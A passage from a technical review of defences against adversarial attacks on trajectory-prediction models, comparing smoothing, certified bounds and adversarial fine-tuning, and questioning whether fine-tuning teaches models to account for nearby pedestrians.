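Cao and colleagues tested these defences on AgentFormer as baselines for RobustTraj. The table gives the best-of-five ADE in metres for a 1 m budget. The last column gives results for the attack with limits on speed and acceleration, which they ran on only some of the models.

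| Defence | Clean | 1 m budget only | With physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| Smoothing at test time | 2.41 | 7.44 | – |
| Smoothing at test time, flagged histories only | 2.03 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| Smoothing in training and testing | 2.13 | 6.79 | – |
| Smoothing in training and testing, plus data augmentation | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 3.52 |
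| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

Smoothing in training protected the model as well as plain adversarial training did, and it reduced clean accuracy less than half as much. With a 0.5 m budget, however, adversarial training was somewhat better, at 3.81 m against 4.19 m. RobustTraj did far better than either.

Against the physically limited attack, smoothing hardly helped, and one version was slightly worse than no defence. The limits probably exclude much of the jagged motion that a filter would remove. Zhang and colleagues also measured their 26% reduction under physical limits, but with other models and data, so the benefit may not carry over from one predictor to another.

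### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input many times and averages the predictions. For a predictor $f$, the smoothed predictor is

$$g(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[f(X+\eta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X+\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the model makes a strange forecast only in a small region around one history, few of the noisy copies fall into that region, so the average hardly changes.

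However, averaging doesn't help against ordinary extrapolation. The noise has a mean of zero, so averaging changes neither the forecast nor the worst-case error of the last-step rule, or of any other linear rule. Also training on noisy histories can help, because the model can then learn that the last step is unreliable and give it less weight, as it might in adversarial training.

Schumann and colleagues (March 2026) averaged forecasts over 20 noisy copies of the input. They added the noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, from which a vehicle model computed a new path that a car could drive. They also trained some models on noisy histories, with fresh noise at each epoch. This takes about as much computation as normal training. They attacked the models with the 2025 method that keeps the car's real future reachable.

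The table shows the ADE in metres for Trajectron++ and ADAPT, a predictor from 2023, on left turns in a simulator (the L-GAP dataset) and on German roundabouts (rounD). The noise level is 0.25 m throughout. "Control noise" is noise in the acceleration and steering.

| Model and recordings | Smoothing | Clean | 0.25 m attack | 0.5 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | none | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
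| | position noise | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns | none | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.95 |
| | control noise | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
| | position noise | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| | control noise, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | none | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | control noise | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

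The abstract states that smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings". This is true of the settings shown for three of the four combinations, but not for Trajectron++ on roundabouts, where smoothing helped most. Training with control noise reduced the error under the 0.25 m attack from 4.99 m to 0.49 m but more than tripled the clean error, from 0.12 m to 0.38 m. Every other smoothing setting for this model also at least doubled the clean error. The paper's discussion mentions the exception, but its conclusion again describes the loss as marginal at most.

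The gains for Trajectron++ on left turns are only 1–4%, which could be chance, since the paper reports one figure per setting. Results also depend heavily on the choice of noise. Position noise of 0.25 m raised ADAPT's clean error on roundabouts from 0.54 m to 1.50 m. Without retraining, control noise of 1 m raised Trajectron++'s error under the smallest attack from 4.99 m to 10.60 m. An engineer would therefore have to test several settings for each model.

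Schumann and colleagues don't state whether they computed the attacks against the smoothed models, but some of the results suggest that they didn't. With position noise of 1 m, ADAPT's error on left turns was 6.58 m on clean data and 5.72 m under the largest attack. An attack on the smoothed model could have avoided lowering the error by leaving the history unchanged, so this attack either targeted a different model or failed to find a useful gradient through the noise. Smoothing could give considerably weaker protection against an adaptive attacker than these results suggest.

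### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a bound that holds for every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no known attack can find. *TrajPAC*, an early attempt to certify trajectory predictors, approximates the unchanged predictor with a linear formula. Bahari and colleagues object that its result depends on the noise used to fit the formula and that the method often needs more than 30,000 samples. They used randomised smoothing instead and found that the median of the noisy forecasts gave much tighter bounds than the mean.

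For each predicted coordinate, let $q_p(X)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall. The smoothed forecast $g(X)$ is the median, $q_{0.5}(X)$. If the total size of the perturbation $\delta$ is at most $R$, then

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; g(X+\delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $R = 0.1$ m and $\sigma = 0.2$ m, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy histories by half a standard deviation, which can raise the probability of any outcome from 31% to at most 50%. The median therefore can't pass the value that 31% of the original noisy forecasts exceed. This argument makes no assumptions about the network.

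The radius $R$ limits the size of the whole perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A radius of 0.1 m allows all nine observed positions to move by 3.3 cm each. That is close to the 3 cm limit in the fine-tuning experiment but far below the 0.2 m used in the main S-ATTack tests.

Bahari and colleagues certified three pedestrian predictors on TrajNet++ with this radius. They first cleaned each noisy history with a Wiener filter, a standard method for removing noise from signals. At a final error of 1.2 m, the filter reduced the size of the bound for the predictor EqMotion from 1.20 m to 0.78 m.

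| Model | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Guaranteed worst FDE | Collision rate, original | Collision rate, smoothed | Collision not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional Pooling | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.4% | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 8.8% | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.1% | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing raised the final error by 2–8%, similar to the 4% from adversarial fine-tuning. It hardly changed the collision rate on clean data. This rate counts collisions between a predicted path and the path a neighbour actually took. The last column gives the share of scenes in which a neighbour lies inside the bounds. Many of these scenes may be safe under every allowed perturbation, because the bounds cover a larger area than the forecasts can reach.

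An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case collision rate, while a certificate gives an upper bound, which adversarial training alone doesn't provide. S-ATTack causes collisions in 14.7% of scenes after fine-tuning, so the true worst-case rate for that model is at least 14.7% and could be much higher. If a certificate can't rule out collisions in 49% of scenes, the worst-case rate for the certified model is at most 49%. These two figures don't bracket a single rate, because they come from different models and count different collisions.

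The bounds still indicate how sensitive the models are. At a final error of 1.21 m, the certified bound extends 0.76 m from the forecast for AutoBot and 1.1 m for Directional Pooling. Perturbations of the same total size could move the last-step rule's final forecast by 1.8 m and that of a straight line fitted to all nine positions by only 0.2 m, so the smoothed networks fall between these two predictors.

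A tight bound doesn't imply a good forecast. Bahari and colleagues point out that a model smoothed with infinite noise would always predict the same thing and have the tightest possible bounds. Their bounds are estimates, because the published code takes the percentiles from 100 noisy forecasts with no allowance for sampling error. With $\sigma = 0.2$ m, the true 69th percentile could plausibly be anywhere from the 60th to the 78th of the sorted forecasts. Computing the 100 forecasts takes less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, so a larger sample seems practical.

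### Certifying several possible futures

Averaging is risky when a model outputs several futures, since the average of a left turn and a right turn may be a path straight into an obstacle. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (August 2026) addresses predictors with random outputs. In *TrajRS* (June 2026), Zhang and colleagues group the noisy forecasts by similarity and choose an actual forecast from the middle of each group.

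Their certificate answers a yes-or-no question, namely whether the forecast's error stays below a threshold $s$. They run the model on noisy histories, count how often the answer is yes, and calculate a cautious lower limit $\underline{p}$ on that probability. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

For example, noise of 0.4 m and a lower limit of 95% certify a radius of 0.66 m. If the combined shift of everyone's positions stays within this radius, noisy forecasts are guaranteed to still meet the threshold at least half the time.

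The main experiments used 10,000 noisy copies for each of 500 scenes per dataset and a threshold of 2 m for the best-of-20 ADE. These are the errors on the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings, in metres:

| Model | Original | Noise 0.1 m | Noise 0.4 m | Noise 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| MID | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
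| MemoNet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The improvements may come from grouping the forecasts rather than from the noise, as Zhang and colleagues also think. The original model draws 20 forecasts, while the smoothed one groups 200,000 and chooses 20 representative paths, which is an advantage even without an attack. Grouping forecasts from unaltered histories would give a fairer baseline. MemoNet became much less accurate despite the advantage of grouping.

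They also certified all of a model's possible forecasts instead of only the best one, using individual recorded paths. On one path, with noise of 0.3 m and a 2 m threshold, Trajectron++ and MID reached a radius of 0.73 m, about the most that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at that noise level. AgentFormer and MemoNet got no certificate at 2 m, but reached radii of 0.70 m and 0.56 m with a 5 m threshold.

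These thresholds are loose. If a predictor forecasts that a pedestrian walking at 0.75 m/s will stand still, its ADE over twelve steps is 1.95 m, which would count as safe. The calculation also needs the recorded future, so it can be used to evaluate a predictor in advance but not to warn a car on the road. Like most adversarial training, it also treats that future as correct for every altered history.

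Even so, the certificates provide evidence of robustness that adversarial training does not. Zhang and colleagues attacked the original models with PGD to estimate an upper limit on the share of scenes in which those models were safe at each radius. The smoothed models' certified share exceeded that limit until close to the largest radius the method could certify.

### More varied training data

Training on a wider range of roads and drivers might also make a predictor more robust. *STEP* trained predictors on rounD, on the larger and more varied Argoverse 2, or on Argoverse 2 followed by brief fine-tuning on rounD, then tested them on roundabouts. Each cell shows the best-of-six ADE in metres, first without an attack and then under a 1 m attack.

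| Model | rounD only | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then rounD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 → 2.32 | 3.06 → 3.61 | 1.82 → 2.36 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 → 14.49 | 5.00 → 9.30 | 1.88 → 12.28 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 → 10.23 | 3.21 → 8.33 | 1.27 → 9.64 |

Fine-tuning AutoBot and Wayformer on roundabouts restored the clean accuracy they had lost when trained only on Argoverse 2, but it removed most of the added robustness. Varied data made almost no difference to ADAPT, which was already robust.

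The comparison favours Argoverse 2, because the experimenters computed every attack against models trained on rounD. The other models faced only transferred attacks, and direct attacks might have done more damage.

The attack budget also mattered surprisingly little. A 0.25 m attack aimed at ADAPT raised AutoBot's error to 14.48 m, almost exactly as much as a 1 m attack aimed at AutoBot itself. This suggests that something other than which model the perturbation targeted caused the damage. The attack rebuilds each history with a vehicle model, which makes it smoother than the original recording, and AutoBot may predict badly on such paths. Passing unaltered histories through the same vehicle model would test this. The large errors of Trajectron++ on roundabouts in the smoothing experiment may have the same cause.

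If the cause is an unfamiliar kind of recording, research on transfer between datasets is relevant. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) trained predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on unattacked inputs from Waymo Open Motion. Representing paths as polynomials and augmenting the training data both improved results on the new dataset.

### Combining smoothing with adversarial training

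Cao and colleagues' comparison includes a baseline that uses both smoothing and data augmentation, which is the closest thing to a combined defence. They describe the augmentation as adversarial examples, although Zhang and colleagues' original version used random perturbations. With a 1 m budget, AgentFormer's error was 7.22 m with augmentation alone, 6.79 m with smoothing alone and 6.62 m with both, so combining them added little.

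There seems to be no published study that combines randomised smoothing with adversarial training for trajectories. For image classifiers, Salman and colleagues did this in 2019, in a paper that Schumann and colleagues cite. The equivalent for a trajectory predictor would attack and train the averaged forecast:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\bigg[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_\theta(X+\delta+\eta_i),\, Y\Big)\bigg].$$

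With 20 noisy copies and a two-step attack, each update would take about 60 passes through the network instead of three. The combination could tighten the certified bounds, which depend on how much the forecasts vary between noisy copies. Median smoothing works with any predictor, so a first test could avoid new training by applying it to a model before and after adversarial fine-tuning and comparing the certified bounds at the same clean error.

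## Whether the model has learned to avoid collisions

Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on S-ATTack improves a predictor's "social understanding", but their measure, how often Directional Pooling predicts a collision, is narrower than that. A model can predict fewer collisions by reacting less to small changes in a person's history, without using any information about the neighbours. The published experiments don't rule out this simpler explanation, and recent work on other predictors shows that a model can become more robust without getting better at identifying which neighbours matter.

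### The case for social understanding

Saadatnejad and colleagues base this claim on two results. Fine-tuning on attacked inputs more than halved collisions under attack and slightly reduced those on clean data, while fine-tuning on random noise did neither.

The noise comparison is the better argument. If training on any disturbed history prevented collisions by making forecasts steadier, training on noise should have prevented them too. The drop on clean data would be more direct evidence, since it involves no attacker, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

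Even a real drop in collisions could come from steadier forecasts rather than learned avoidance. Measurement errors shift a forecast that extends a pedestrian's last step much more than one that fits a straight line to the whole history, and a large shift can make one pedestrian's predicted path collide with another's. A steadier predictor would therefore produce fewer accidental collisions on clean data as well.

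### How collisions can fall without any use of neighbours

Suppose two people's forecasts end 0.9 m apart on clean data. With a 3 cm budget, an attack can move the endpoint of the last-step rule's forecast by 0.75 m, which leaves a gap of 0.15 m and counts as a collision. The same budget moves the endpoint of the fitted line's forecast by only 0.16 m, which leaves a gap of 0.74 m. The fitted line resists the attack, but not because it has learned to avoid collisions, since neither rule takes the neighbour's position as an input.

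The effect is also large across many scenes. At the last step, the attack can force a collision with anyone within 0.95 m of the last-step forecast, but only within 0.36 m of the fitted line. If neighbours were spread evenly over the ground, switching rules would cut the number of people the attack can reach by 86%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning achieved in Directional Pooling.

The training loss can push a network in the same direction. Let $J_{11}$ describe how small changes in person 1's history affect person 1's own forecast, and $J_{j1}$ how they affect the forecast for neighbour $j$. With squared error, the loss on an attacked input is approximately

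$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat Y^1 + J_{11}\delta - Y^1\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq 1}\lVert \hat Y^j + J_{j1}\delta - Y^j\rVert^2.$$

If the clean forecasts are already good, training lowers this loss mainly by making $J_{11}\delta$ and $J_{j1}\delta$ small. A smaller $J_{11}$ makes person 1's forecast steadier, while a smaller $J_{j1}$ makes the neighbours' forecasts react less to person 1. The loss penalises forecasts in which a neighbour steps aside, just as it penalises those in which person 1 veers off course, so fine-tuning could weaken any avoidance the model had already learned.

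A loss that counts only person 1's error, like the one Kothari and colleagues introduced, would neither penalise nor reward the neighbours' reactions. The 2021 paper doesn't specify the loss or the target used in fine-tuning, so this argument relies on what the procedure is likely to have been. If the target was the recorded future, fine-tuning also added no new examples of people avoiding each other, because it paired each altered history with a future on which the model had already trained.

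The noise comparison doesn't rule out this explanation. Random shifts rarely line up with the directions in which a forecast is most sensitive, while the attack searches for them. Training on the attack could therefore reduce the model's sensitivity in those directions much more than training on noise, even if the model makes no use of neighbours.

### Frozen neighbours, transferred perturbations and staged crossings

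The best evidence that the original models react to other people comes from a variation on the attack. In one scene, Saadatnejad and colleagues held the neighbours' forecasts fixed during the search, so the search steered person 1 towards where a neighbour would otherwise have been. When the full model processed the altered history, the neighbour's forecast also moved and the paths didn't collide. The ordinary attack, which takes these reactions into account, had succeeded in the same scene. Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that the models have some limited social understanding.

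The result shows a reaction, but not necessarily avoidance. A shift in the neighbour's forecast in almost any direction can make a perturbation aimed at the neighbour's old position miss. A stronger test would count, over many scenes, how often the forecast moves away from person 1 rather than towards them.

The perturbations also transfer between models. The table shows the share of scenes with a predicted collision when a perturbation computed against one model is applied to another model's input.

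| Model receiving the perturbation | From Social-LSTM | From Social-Attention | From Social-GAN | From Directional Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 89.8% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| Social-Attention | 53.0% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 70.0% |
| Social-GAN | 40.8% | 59.7% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Directional Pooling | 88.4% | 81.3% | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Social Force (rule-based) | 0.69% | 0.70% | 1.30% | 0.60% |

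Transferred perturbations caused collisions in 69% of scenes on average, compared with 87% for direct attacks. The four learned models handle neighbours differently, so their shared weakness may come from something else, such as how they extend a person's own recent motion. Fine-tuning could correct that without improving how the models use neighbours.

The Social Force model avoided collisions in about 99% of the altered scenes, so the altered histories don't make a collision unavoidable. A model that had learned to avoid collisions could keep people apart even if it treated the altered positions as correct.

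Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest two reasons for the common weakness. The learned models have no built-in rule for avoiding collisions, and the training data may be too limited to cover the altered histories. Both reasons are plausible, and a few passes over attacked copies of the same scenes would not obviously fix either problem.

The experimenters also staged crossings without an attack, in which two pedestrians approached each other on paths that would meet at a chosen future step. They ran each version 1,000 times with a little random noise. Both Directional Pooling and Social-LSTM had high collision rates. The rates were higher for early meetings, when there is little time to change course, but they didn't fall steadily for later ones. In one illustrated example, Social-LSTM predicted a collision, while the Social Force model predicted slowing in time to avoid one.

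This experiment is well suited to separating the two explanations because the histories are already steady. A model that simply extends them will predict that the two people collide, no matter how little it reacts to perturbations. But the published crossings cover only the original models.

### Do predictors use their neighbours?

Other researchers have examined this question directly. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. Let $e(S)$ be the model's error when it receives only the inputs in the set $S$. The contribution of input $i$, out of $n$ inputs, is

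$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(e(S) - e(S\cup\{i\})\big).$$

An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it reduces the error, over all orders in which one could add the inputs. Suppose that a model's error is 2.00 m with no information, 1.90 m with only a neighbour's history, 0.60 m with only the person's own history and 0.56 m with both. The neighbour's history reduces the error by 0.10 m if added first and by 0.04 m if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.07 m. The same calculation gives 1.37 m for the person's own history.

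Makansi and colleagues removed a neighbour by cutting the connection that carries that neighbour's information into the network, and removed the predicted person's own history by replacing it with that of a person standing still. They then averaged the largest contribution of any neighbour in each scene over the dataset. This score was close to zero on two pedestrian benchmarks and nuScenes, and a random person inserted from elsewhere scored about as high as the real neighbours.

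Two of the models also appeared in the S-ATTack experiments. Removing all neighbours left Social-STGCNN's best-of-K ADE at 0.45 m on the ETH and UCY recordings and changed PECNet's only from 9.29 to 9.28 pixels on drone recordings. Yet S-ATTack had made both models predict collisions in most scenes from the same data sources. If a model hardly uses information about neighbours, a collision attack mainly measures how far a small perturbation can move one person's forecast.

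The same kinds of model can use neighbours when neighbours matter enough in the data. On recordings of basketball games, removing the other players raised the ADE of Trajectron++ by 36%, and by 57% for a version with separate connections to each player. Training on richer recordings therefore seems to help a model learn about interaction, but training on attacked copies of ordinary recordings may not.

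Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion by retraining models with different inputs. A plain feed-forward network had an ADE of 0.42 m with no neighbours. The error rose to 0.47 m when the network was given the histories of the 12 nearest neighbours, and was still 0.44 m when it was given those neighbours' true future positions. A recurrent network showed the same pattern, with errors of 0.41, 0.45 and 0.44 m. The constant velocity model, which simply extends the last observed step, had a slightly lower error than all of these, at 0.39 m.

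Their networks received the neighbours' positions as a simple list, which is probably a poor input for learning interactions. Displacement error is also a weak measure of avoidance. If someone deviates by 30 cm for three of the twelve predicted steps, missing the detour adds at most 7.5 cm to the average displacement error in that scene. If this happens in one scene in ten, the average over all scenes rises by less than 1 cm.

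This helps to reconcile these studies with the results of Kothari and colleagues, who found that Directional Pooling improved the collision rate far more than the ADE. Directional Pooling evidently learned something from its neighbours, even if many predictors didn't. An attribution study of the fine-tuned model should therefore replace the error $e(S)$ with the collision rate, because it could otherwise easily miss collision avoidance.

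### Removing people from the scene

A predictor should change its forecast when a road user who affects the outcome is removed from the scene, but not when an irrelevant one is. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waymo driving recordings. Five people watched each scene and marked the road users that influenced the autonomous vehicle's driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% of road users met this standard.

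Deleting all the irrelevant road users raised the average error of MultiPath++ only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, because improvements in some scenes offset losses in others. The average absolute change per scene was 0.141 m, or 38% of the original error, compared with 25% to 35% for the other models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models partly use other vehicles to infer where the road is, which would explain why some forecasts left the road after the deletions.

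The models distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 m on average, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 m. Yet deleting the relevant road users made MultiPath++ more accurate in 42.7% of scenes. This is surprising because the recorded path still contained the driver's reaction to them.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues argue in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) that this test exaggerates the models' sensitivity to irrelevant road users. Someone can affect a driver indirectly, by making another person slow down, and the labellers didn't have to trace these indirect effects. Several people who are individually irrelevant can also matter together. Alahi worked on both this paper and S-ATTack.

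They used a crowd simulator with explicit rules for avoiding collisions, so they could rerun each scene without one person. Let $y$ be the main pedestrian's true path and $y_i$ the path after removing neighbour $i$. The true effect of that neighbour is $\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y - y_i\rVert$, averaged over time. The effect that a predictor implies is the distance between its forecasts for the two versions, $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i = \lVert \hat y - \hat y_i\rVert$. With $K$ neighbours, the average causal error is

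$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i - \mathcal{E}_i\big|.$$

Across six models, this error was 0.024 to 0.049 for irrelevant neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 for neighbours with a direct effect, and 0.35 to 0.72 for those with an indirect effect. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours but underestimate the influence of relevant ones.

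The low error for irrelevant neighbours is weak evidence of understanding, since a model that ignored every neighbour would also have almost no error on them, though it would fail on the relevant ones. This makes the measure useful for studying fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only reduces sensitivity, the implied effects should shrink and the error for relevant neighbours should rise, whereas that error should fall if the model learns which neighbours matter.

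Rahimi and colleagues also trained a model on the simulated effects. Their ranking method penalises the network unless removing a more influential person changes its internal representation more than removing a less influential one. The method improved the network's estimates of causal effects and its accuracy in denser crowds. On real basketball data, combining it with ordinary training reduced the ADE from 0.562 m to 0.544 m. The gain is small, but the training examples contain information about who influences whom, which S-ATTack's examples don't clearly provide.

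### More robust without better use of neighbours

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) found almost the combination that the rival explanation predicts for adversarial fine-tuning. They added an information bottleneck to several vehicle predictors to limit how much information about the neighbours reaches the rest of the network. The bottleneck made LAformer about three times less sensitive to random noise in the input, but the model also benefited less from its neighbours. Including them lowered the best-of-ten ADE by 0.076 m without the bottleneck and by 0.047 m with it, though some of that difference may be chance.

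In two models trained on Waymo data, the bottleneck reduced sensitivity to removing both relevant and irrelevant road users, but it hardly made the models more selective. MTR was 4.9 times as sensitive to removing relevant road users as irrelevant ones before the bottleneck was added, and 5.0 times afterwards. For EDA, the ratio rose from 4.3 to 4.4. Jost and colleagues conclude that the method improves robustness but not the ability to distinguish causal from non-causal road users. However, in MTR, the relevant road users that consistently helped the forecasts became more helpful on average.

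The study also shows that newer predictors don't ignore their neighbours. Removing all neighbours raised MTR's error from 0.700 m to 0.893 m. However, when Jost and colleagues trained the nuScenes model QEANet five times, which neighbours were helpful varied across the five versions almost as much as chance would predict. A fair test of fine-tuning should therefore compare each fine-tuned model with its own starting weights and repeat this over several training runs.

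A model can also react sensibly in some scenes without the information needed to predict whether a collision is likely. Wong, Xia and You (2023), in *SocialCircle*, inserted an artificial neighbour into real pedestrian scenes, and several forecasts moved away from that neighbour. A faster or closer neighbour had a stronger effect. But the model's input includes each neighbour's position and speed without the direction of travel, so it doesn't show whether someone is approaching or leaving. In one example, forecasts moved away from a neighbour who didn't seem to be on a collision course.

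### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to fine-tune a predictor that has no access to neighbours, such as the recurrent network that Kothari and colleagues used for comparison. S-ATTack can still move one person's forecast into another's, so the same fine-tuning procedure can be used. If the collision rate under attack fell by about 60%, as it did for Directional Pooling, the improvement wouldn't require any social understanding. If it fell much less, Directional Pooling probably did use information about neighbours to resist the attack.

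The other tests compare Directional Pooling before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | If the model uses neighbours better | If it only reacts less |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all neighbours on clean data | collisions rise more than before | collisions rise by the same amount or less |
| Repeat the attribution study with collisions as the measure | neighbours contribute more | neighbours contribute the same or less |
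| Stage crossings without an attack | fewer collisions | about as many collisions |
| Remove one person in a simulator | implied effects move closer to the true ones | implied effects shrink |
| Insert someone who approaches or walks away | the two forecasts differ more | the two forecasts differ less |

Fine-tuning might both make a person's own forecast steadier and teach the model to react more to others. Measuring $J_{11}$ and $J_{j1}$ separately would show this, although a larger $J_{j1}$ would be progress only if the neighbour's forecast moved in a sensible direction.

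A harder test would use behaviour that the attack never targeted. The benchmark by Kothari and colleagues has a separate category for people who follow a leader and adjust their speed and direction in response. An experimenter could make the leader slow down during the observed history and check whether the model predicts that the follower will slow too. A model that learned more about interaction from fine-tuning should predict this slowing at least as well as before, while one that learned to react less to all recent changes would predict it worse.

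Groups are a useful test because companions walk close together. A model that has only learned to keep people apart might predict that friends drift away from each other, which would lower the collision rate but make the forecast less realistic. The test should therefore measure the distance between companions as well as collisions. *Social NCE* (2020) trains a network to distinguish real future positions from ones too close to a neighbour. This reduced the collision rate in group scenes from 7.4% to 4.7% for one model and from 6.5% to 5.9% for another, with no loss of accuracy in either.

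When a predictor outputs several futures, the scoring has to treat the group as a whole. If a model produces 20 futures for each of two companions, the usual best-of-20 error can pair any of one person's futures with any of the other's, which allows 400 combinations. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) scores only the 20 futures in which the model predicted both people together, so a model that predicts each companion's left turn in a different future gets no credit for predicting that both turn left.

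Nobody seems to have published any of these comparisons for an adversarially fine-tuned trajectory predictor. Saadatnejad and colleagues ran the frozen-neighbour test and the staged crossings only on the original models and left group behaviour to future work. Most of the tests would need little computation, since they only require forecasts from the weights before and after fine-tuning. The staged crossings would be the easiest to start with, because the experiment already exists.
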